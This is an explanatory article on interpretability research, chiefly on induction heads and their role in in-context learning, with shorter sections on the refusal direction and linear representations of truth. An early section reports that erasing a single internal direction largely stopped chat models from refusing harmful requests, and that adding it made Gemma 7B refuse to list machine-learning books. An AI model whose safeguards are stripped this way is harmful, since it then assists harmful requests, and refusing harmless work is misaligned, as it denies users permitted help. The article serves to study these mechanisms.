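# Early Demonstrations in AI Alignment Research That Held Up Under Systematic Testing

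## The three findings and what holding up means

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Interpretability research, a neighboring field, studies the computations inside trained models, partly because they may show whether a model is aligned. Work in both fields often begins with a demonstration, which is a striking example of an effect, shown before anyone has measured how general the effect is. A demonstration holds up if a stated version of its claim remains true after tests that could have shown it false. The stated version matters because it is usually narrower than the claim that first drew attention.

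Three findings about language models have gone through years of such tests: induction heads, the refusal direction and linear representations of truth.

### What people first saw

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models far smaller than any in commercial use. They ran one model on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book and noticed components that linked a repeated word fragment to whatever had followed it the last time. The model reads the name Dursley as "D", "urs" and "ley", and when "D" appeared again, these components made "urs" more likely. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that one well-known paragraph proves little, so they also tested random sequences repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help. The same components still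 found the earlier match and copied what came next. The finding was appealing because a trained network turned out to contain a rule simple enough to state in one sentence, and the rule worked even on random text.

Chat models refuse harmful requests because their developers train them to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended on a single pattern, or direction, in the model's internal numbers. Erasing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that this would be unethical. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had not thought the result was a big deal. In a later comment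 on the post that announced it, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda guessed that it caught on because it was hard to fake and easy to do, and because many readers were new to the idea that a concept can be a single direction.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country, and plotted the models' internal activations for each statement as a point in two dimensions. In the larger models, the true statements separated visibly from the false ones, although the prompts didn't ask about truth. Burns and colleagues had already searched for a truth-like pattern without using true-or-false labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). If such a pattern is real, it might serve as a lie detector, and this possibility motivated later work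 such as *Truth is Universal* (2024).

Researchers are still working on all three findings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces how an induction head forms during training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents a toy model in which truth becomes readable because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal have different directions, but adding any of these directions to a model has much the same effect.

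### How a language model processes text

All three findings are about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

On entry, the model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers. That list starts the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A typical layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their results to the stream. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of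 Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the stream after layer *l* is

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + f(*l*),

where a is the output of the attention heads and f is the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add, information stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

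An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's information the head copies. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token's stream a record of the token just before it, so the stream at "urs" shows that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, the induction head matches it to that record, attends to "urs" and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. This takes two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models.

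A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They differ from text to text, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

In-context learning is when a model improves using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. There are two common ways to measure it, and people have often treated them as the same measure.

- **Few-shot accuracy** is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ten examples.
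- **Token-loss difference** is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came, so lower is better. Suppose the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. The difference is 0.4, and with natural logarithms this means that the typical probability on the right token has grown by a factor of about 1.5.

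*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used the loss measure and called it the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt gave it the plainer name because removing certain attention heads can worsen one measure while barely affecting the other.

### A worked example with two numbers

Interpretability researchers often treat a list of activations as a point in space, with one dimension for each number. A direction is an arrow in that space, representing a fixed pattern across the activations. Real models have too many dimensions to draw, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

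The difference in means is the direction from the average activation on one set of texts to the average on another. For example, two texts that contain a concept, such as a harmful request, might have activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two texts without it might have activations (1,1) and (1,3). The average is (4,2) with the concept and (1,2) without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3,0). This points entirely along the first coordinate, so scaled to length one it is (1,0).

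| Text | Activations | Score along (1,0) | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (3,1) | 3 | (0,1) |
| With the concept | (5,3) | 5 | (0,3) |
| Without it | (1,1) | 1 | (0,1) |
| Without it | (1,3) | 1 | (0,3) |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. Here the weights are 1 and 0, so the sum is just the first number, and any cut-off between 1 and 3 sorts all four texts correctly.

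AUROC scores such a ranking without a cut-off. It compares each text that has the concept with each text that lacks it, and gives the fraction of pairs in which the text with the concept scores higher, counting a tie as half. The first number ranks all four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The second ranks one pair correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on two, which gives 0.5, the level expected by chance. A probe that used the first number with its sign flipped would score 0 because it would rank every pair in reverse. Such a reversal can happen when a researcher applies a probe to a new kind of text.

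Ablation means removing a component or direction from a running model to see what changes. To remove a direction, compute how far the activations extend along it and subtract that part:

x′ = x − (x · r) r,

where x is the list of activations and r is the direction at length one. For (5,3) the part along (1,0) is 5, so the subtraction takes away (5,0) and leaves (0,3). The last column of the table shows what this does to the whole set. The two groups become identical, and no later layer could tell them apart. In a real model other directions may carry the same information, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the model ignores the concept.

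Steering instead adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. For example, adding (3,0) to (1,3) gives (4,3). Adding (3,0) to the activations of both texts without the concept moves their average to (4,2), which is also the average for the texts with the concept.

The ablation set the first number to 0, a value it had in none of the four texts. A model that receives activations unlike any it met in training may break for that reason alone, and an experimenter could then wrongly attribute the damage to the missing concept. Rai and colleagues describe two less disruptive methods. Mean ablation puts in the average value, here 2.5. Resampling puts in the value from another text, such as 1. But if the normal values lie around a circle, their mean is at the center, where no real text falls. Researchers face the same choices when they remove a whole attention head.

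### Four claims inside one demonstration

A plot or transcript can suggest that an effect exists, that it causes the behavior, that it appears in other models and data, and that it is useful. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Even existence is easy to get wrong in high dimensions. Given four texts and a few thousand numbers for each, some direction will almost certainly separate them however the experimenter labels them, even at random. A probe's good score therefore means little until someone tests the probe on new texts and compares its score with that of a random direction or a random head.

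Showing that a component causes a behavior requires an intervention. Early studies of transformers treated the tokens a head attended to as an explanation of the model's answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers rejected that view after they started removing heads and found that some with high average attention mattered very little. Even a successful intervention answers only part of the question. A component is necessary if removing it breaks the behavior, and sufficient, at least to some degree, if restoring it alone brings the behavior back in a disrupted model. When two heads do the same job, each can look unnecessary because the other still does that job when one is removed.

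A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the concept. Marks and Tegmark found that for plain statements about cities, truth had a 0.85 correlation with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A probe that detected only how probable the text was would have looked like a truth probe on that data.

The value of a result from one small model depends on whether the effect appears in other models. If the same structures form in every model, work on small ones carries over to large ones; otherwise, as Rai and colleagues point out, every new model needs its own investigation. Usefulness is a separate question, because an effect can be real, causal and universal and still be less useful than a method that takes fewer resources and ignores the model's internals. A probe that tracks the wrong thing can also be useful until the data change.

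A finding can hold up on one claim and fail on another. When Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, they graded their evidence by claim and by model. For the smallest models, which had only attention heads, they rated the evidence "strong" and causal, both that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For large models, they rated the evidence for the majority claim "medium" and correlational. Later work by Yin and Steinhardt justified this caution. They removed induction heads while sparing heads important to a rival mechanism, and in models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as little as when they removed heads at random. Those models do contain induction heads, however. Whether "the induction heads result" held up therefore depends on the claim, and the four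 claims are assessed separately below.

### Who needs the judgment, and in what order

These distinctions matter most to people about to commit resources, such as a researcher choosing next year's project or a funder deciding whether a new result deserves more staff and computing power. A mistake can waste those resources. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break activations down into many separate, readable concepts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors. It had tracked how accurately the tools reconstructed activations, but nobody knew how to judge their usefulness from that number, and the team learned far more from trying them on concrete tasks. Contrary to one prediction, probes built on sparse autoencoders mostly did not cope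 better with unfamiliar data.

Six checks cover the four claims. Their order depends partly on logic, since an intervention is hard to interpret without an agreed measure of what it should change, and partly on the resources each check requires.

1. Measure the effect. Define it tightly enough to count, then count it beyond the examples that made it famous.
2. Test a rival explanation. Look for another mechanism that would produce the same measurements, and set up a case where the two predict different results.
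3. Intervene. Remove the component or direction, add it back, and compare the result with what a random one does.
4. Change the data. Try texts on which the concept and its usual companions come apart, such as true statements that sound unlikely.
5. Repeat the finding elsewhere, on other models and preferably with other researchers at the controls.
6. Try to use it on a task that someone cares about, against the best simple method already available.

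## Define and measure the effect: induction heads

A demonstration becomes testable once researchers can measure the effect, which took two papers for induction heads. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in December 2021, in models with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues, an overlapping group at Anthropic, defined a score based on that description. They applied it to 34 models throughout training and compared the results with how much context improved those models' predictions.

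### The mechanism on four tokens

In the sequence K 7 Q K, the next token is 7 if the text is repeating itself, because 7 followed K the first time. Two heads, one in each layer, produce this prediction together.

The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, leaves a record of the preceding token at each position.

| Position | Token | Record added by the first layer | Matches a query for K? |
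|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | None | No |
| 2 | 7 | K came before | Yes |
| 3 | Q | 7 came before | No |
| 4 | K | Q came before | No |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 4, its query represents the current token, K. Its keys come from the records rather than the tokens, so only the key at position 2 matches. The head attends there and copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of 7. The match doesn't depend on the token being copied, so the same steps work with any other token in place of 7. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text and does nothing.

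Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights, because attention plots alone would have been weak evidence for this account. If the account is right, the weights that compare queries with keys should favor identical tokens, and the weights that turn an attended token into a prediction should favor that same token. They scored every head in the model on both properties, and all the induction heads scored very high on both.

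The real circuits are somewhat more complicated than the table shows. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected version still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of the simple account. His group trained its own two-layer models, replaced a head's attention with an idealized version, and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the rule in the table recovered about 65%, and letting the head match two tokens in a row added another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's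 contribution unexplained.

Some models also produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of an earlier head that finds the previous K and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that K.

### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model has no record of the previous token. The head has to compare the final K with each earlier token directly, and a 7 on its own doesn't show that K came before it. In the sequence K 7 Q 3 K, this comparison gives no good basis for favoring 7 over 3.

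A head in a one-layer model can still learn which tokens tend to go together. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models relied on "skip-trigrams", which link an earlier token, the current token and the next one, as in "keep … in mind". The head links the earlier token to the current one and, separately, to the next one, but it doesn't link all three jointly. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

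Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be very large to do the task, so the limit is not just a failure of training. Size here means the number of heads times the length of each token's list of numbers times the bits of precision in each number. The proof uses a text containing many bits, each 0 or 1, with a marker before each bit. One marker is a question mark and the others are zeros. The text ends with a second question mark, and the correct output is the bit that followed the first.

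In a single layer, a bit's influence on the final position depends on the bit and its place in the text, but not on the marker in front of it. The layer therefore combines the bits into the same summary wherever the question mark is, and that summary must be detailed enough to recover any of them. A thousand arbitrary bits cannot be compressed into fewer than a thousand, so the model's size must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a size proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

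### A score for a single head

Elhage and colleagues had used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together, which Olsson and colleagues admitted was vague. Inspecting weights was also much harder in large models with feed-forward blocks. They therefore defined induction heads by behavior. On a random sequence of tokens that repeats, an induction head has to do two things:

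- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came right after the current token's earlier occurrence.
- **Copying:** it raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to.

Random tokens rule out memorized pairs such as "Barack Obama", and also simple copying heads that attend to any earlier word that would fit.

To compute the prefix-matching score, often called the induction score, generate *N* random tokens, repeat them once, and record where the head attends during the second copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score for one head as

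S = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to i = 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes from position i to position j. For example, let the random tokens be P 4 M X, so that the full sequence is P 4 M X P 4 M X and N is 4. Suppose that a head at the second P puts 0.9 of its attention on the first 4. At the second 4 it puts 0.8 on the first M, and at the second M it puts 0.7 on the first X. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.17 on this short sequence, and about 0.01 if the random part were 50 tokens long. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, repeated the block four times, and averaged over ten such sequences.

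The prefix-matching score is easy to compute, but it measures only where a head attends. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but have a negative copying score, meaning they attend to the right token but make it less likely. Yin and Steinhardt, like many later researchers, rank heads by attention alone, which doesn't distinguish heads that copy the token from heads that suppress it. This may matter little in smaller models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports a high correlation between the attention score and a head's measured effect on the output.

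There is also no natural cut-off for what counts as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B. That works for choosing heads to remove, but it can't show whether a model has induction heads at all, because every model has a top 2%.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Bajaj and colleagues report average scores from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for the base version of Mistral-7B, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. Yin and Steinhardt use a nearly identical formula but describe a few high-scoring heads and a long tail of low-scoring ones in the models they tested. An average of 0.54 would mean that a typical Mistral head puts more than half of its attention on one token out of more than a thousand, which is hard to reconcile with a long tail of low scores. The models differ,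 but anyone who wants to compare scores across papers should rerun the measurement first.

Theorists use "induction head" for the task itself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, specifies an induction head as a function from strings to strings. In this sense, a model that outputs the right token has performed induction, whatever its individual heads do. A claim that a model "has induction heads" could therefore refer to a circuit, a score on random tokens or a correct output, and each needs different evidence.

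### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues had a score for heads and a score for in-context learning, so they could check whether the two rise together. Their 34 models included small ones with one to six layers, some with feed-forward blocks and some without, and a series of full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also trained versions of the small models on a second dataset of only books, and added a few models with an altered architecture. They trained each model once, saving 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale model.

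They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, in nats. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. When loss falls by one nat, the typical probability on the right token grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

Before the jump, the models predicted the 500th token less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th, a factor of at most 1.16 in probability. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.5, and stayed there. For the largest models, this window covers 1% to 2% of training, yet more than 75% of the final difference appeared within it. Olsson and colleagues called the jump a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

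Induction heads formed in the same window. In each model with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores for a handful of heads rose sharply from near zero. The overall loss curve had a small bump, the only place in training where it was not convex. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

Individual predictions changed as the mechanism implies, and some got worse. In the Harry Potter paragraph, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the models now predicted it again. Copying explains this new mistake, which general improvement in language modeling would not.

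The timing of the jump is less certain than the jump itself. The paper's main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the technical details give roughly 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Olsson and colleagues argued that no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the jump. In the small models, however, the learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls within the 1 to 3 billion range.

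Aoyama and colleagues later showed that the timing depends heavily on how developers feed data to the model. They varied the batch size *B*, which is how many sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size *C*, the length of each sequence. The number of training tokens *N* at which induction heads begin to form was close to

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million training tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 400 million with a batch size of 512. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size did not help predict the timing, and Olsson and colleagues likewise saw the jump at about the same point in models of very different sizes. But the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to one laboratory's training runs.

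The coincidence in time also doesn't prove that induction heads caused the jump. Olsson and colleagues themselves raised the main alternative, which is that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine its layers. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and another could be responsible for most of the gain.

### Moving the jump

One way to test this is to make induction easier and see whether in-context learning follows. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

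new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1, during training. They called these "smeared" keys. In the sequence K 7 Q K, a head with s = 0.3 gives the 7 a key that is 30% its own and 70% that of K. A query for K can now match it without any help from an earlier layer.

If induction heads cause the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump too, and a two-layer model with smeared keys should show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

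In-context learning developed in the one-layer model and came earlier than usual in the two-layer model. The one-layer result is more informative because it bears directly on the rival explanation, that the jump comes from a general ability to combine layers. That ability can't have produced the jump in a model with only one layer, where making it easy to match on the previous token was enough.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about large models. Olsson and colleagues trained only one- and two-layer models with the altered architecture, and they concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A model with dozens of layers and over a thousand heads could contain other mechanisms and come to rely on them later in training.

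### Removing heads

The strongest evidence comes from ablations. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from the small models at successive snapshots, measuring the loss on 10,000 texts each time. They ran more than 50,000 ablations in total.

To isolate what a head contributes directly, the researchers first ran the model normally and saved where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. Otherwise, removing one head could change where later heads attend, making the damage hard to attribute. However, the method misses a head's effect on where other heads attend. A previous-token head matters mainly by determining where an induction head attends, and freezing the attention patterns preserves that contribution. The previous-token head can therefore look unimportant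 in these results even though the induction head could not have formed its pattern without it.

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small models without feed-forward blocks. The difference is relatively easy to attribute in these models because their output is close to a sum of one term per head plus a term that depends only on the current token. Anything a model gains from earlier tokens therefore has to come through its heads.

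Feed-forward blocks make the results of removing a head harder to interpret because they can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing a head may disrupt a later block for reasons unrelated to the head's normal role, or a block may depend on two heads but work well enough with either. Induction heads still mattered in models with these blocks, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that they account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They also reported cases they could not explain. For example, in the six-layer model with feed-forward blocks, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

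"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test run takes more computation, so the total for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much computation.

### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations at full scale, so they looked for other signs that induction heads in large models do more than copy text. They presented three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. When random text repeats, all three attend to the expected token and raise its probability, so they meet the behavioral definition of induction heads.

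| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the matching next word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier lines of the same category |

To study the translation head, Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the German version, the head attended to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning came next, moving out of sequence where the word order differed. The head's low copying score fits their suggestion that later layers process its output further before it becomes a prediction.

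The pattern-matching test used short lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The first word was a month or a color, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the label depended on which of the four combinations the line used. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. With four equally common categories, the figure would be about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the earlier lines.

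Olsson and colleagues described this as copying by analogy. A basic induction head finds an earlier K and copies what followed it. A more abstract one finds something similar to K, such as the same word in French, and promotes something similar to what followed it. If many heads in large models work like this, the same basic mechanism could support a great deal of in-context learning.

But three chosen heads can't show how common such behavior is. The examples also don't show that the model needs these heads to translate or classify, since nobody removed them to check. Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence as "plausibility", below both causal and correlational evidence. That seems right, because it makes the broad hypothesis worth testing but does little to confirm it.

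### How strong they judged the evidence to be

Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. Their full set of evidence grades for these two claims also covers small models with feed-forward blocks.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
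| Account for most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim in the bottom right cell drew the most attention and has the weakest support. It rests on the jump occurring in large models too, on the smooth resemblance between small and large models in every measurement, and on the chosen heads. Each large model has only about 15 snapshots, so two changes some distance apart in training can easily appear to coincide. Olsson and colleagues also described how the extrapolation from small models might fail. Larger models have more heads, and other kinds of heads that depend on earlier layers might form during the same phase change. Above some size, those heads together could matter more than induction heads.

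"Medium" may be too high a grade for that cell, because all of the evidence for it would look much the same if a second mechanism had formed alongside induction heads and later overtaken them. Still, the published grades let anyone see which experiment was missing.

### What the token-loss difference can hide

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, but they got similar results at other positions, including the last token of an 8,192-token context. The more serious problem is that the measure subtracts one loss from another, so it doesn't show how good the model was to begin with.

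After the phase change, the difference was about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer models to the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their lead within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts, so the equal differences do not show that all the models learn equally from their context. Gaining a further 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting loss, so the same number may reflect different mechanisms in different models, or at different times in the same model. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues thought the case for induction heads was more solid at the phase change than at the end of training.

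The score can even rise when a model's predictions get worse. In the earlier example, the model's loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th. If damage to the model raised those losses to 3.3 and 2.8, the difference would grow from 0.4 to 0.5. Similarly, in the ablations, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' explanation was that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. When an ablation weakens the model's use of general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute, and the score rises.

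*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a comparison of whole models. It compares an ordinary model with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters to a "looped" model that runs some of its layers twice and so needs only 28 distinct ones. Both were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The looped model's loss fell further between the 50th token and later ones, so by the token-loss difference it was the better in-context learner. But its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text, and part of its apparent gain came from its higher loss early in the text. A third model, which began training with few layers and added more by duplicating them, also showed a larger drop in loss than the ordinary model, but its loss was higher until about the 1,000th token.

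The higher scores had some meaning, since both unusual models also beat the ordinary one at solving grade-school math problems after seeing worked examples. But that result came from a separate test. To avoid being misled by the difference alone, Kapl and colleagues also reported the loss at each position and few-shot accuracy.

Olsson and colleagues had a reasonable case for using loss, since it covers every way a model can benefit from earlier text and doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They also acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behavior. But many readers understood "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. The ablations established that in small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. When Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy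 in larger models, they found that it depended mainly on a different group, the function-vector heads.

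## Test a rival explanation: learning from examples in larger models

Induction heads became famous for the broad claim that they explain how a large model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues offered only a hint of this, arguing that repeating an arbitrary sequence is a simple form of few-shot learning. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, objected that a lower loss shows that context helps a model, but not what the model has learned from it. They studied early snapshots of an existing model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its loss on later tokens improved from the start of training, but it began answering in the format of the examples only at around 1.6 billion tokens, and following the pattern behind them at around 4 billion. A test of the broad claim therefore has to measure few-shot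 accuracy directly.

### Removing the top induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran such a test on Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average values. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, since heads in some layers might matter more regardless of their function.

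In one task, the prompt labeled letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The labels have no meaning outside the task, so the model has to learn how to use them from the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten examples, where guessing would score about 50.

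| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing about ten heads erased most of Llama's gain from the repetition examples. Llama lost less on the word pairs, but that loss is harder to attribute to literal copying, because "mango monkey" never appeared among the examples when the query was "mango shark".

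Crosbie and Shutova also tried ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was the exception, since removing induction heads did not clearly do more harm than removing random ones.

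Crosbie and Shutova also tested leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. With this block on the top 1% of heads, Llama scored 65.3% on repetition, not far above the 59.7% it scored without the heads. The heads therefore seem to contribute mostly by attending to these tokens, as induction heads do. They called induction heads "a fundamental mechanism" of in-context learning, but acknowledged that removing one part of a model can't rule out that other parts matter too.

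### Function-vector heads

The main rival explanation comes from research groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, which independently found that a model condenses the task in its prompt into a compact pattern of activations, called a function vector. Adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. The attention heads that supply this pattern are called function-vector heads.

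Yin and Steinhardt compared them with induction heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used Todd's procedure to score each head on each task:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot: cold, tall: short" might become "hot: short, tall: cold". The examples no longer show what the task is.
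3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but put in the head's average output from step 1.

The score is

S = P(correct answer, with the average put in) − P(correct answer, without it).

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged these scores over prompts and tasks.

This score gives function-vector heads an advantage in any comparison based on few-shot accuracy, because it selects heads for their effect on answers. The prefix-matching score selects heads for where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing accuracy on 19 others. Still, a head that matters for one set of word tasks is more likely to matter for another set than a head chosen using random tokens.

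Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. An experimenter who removed the top 10% of heads by induction score would also remove many function-vector heads, and could wrongly attribute the effect of losing them to induction.

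### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and removed heads by rank. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. As Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads, the two kinds of ablation became equally harmful, which one would expect if the two lists increasingly overlapped.

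They then repeated the experiment "with exclusion". To remove 5% of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B, the procedure is:

1. Rank all heads by induction score and, separately, by function-vector score.
2. Protect the top 2% by function-vector score, which is about 20 heads.
3. Go down the induction ranking, skipping protected heads, until there are 51 to remove.
4. Replace the output of each of the 51 with its average over the task data, and measure few-shot accuracy.
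5. Do the same with the roles reversed, protecting the top 20 induction heads, and again with 51 random heads.

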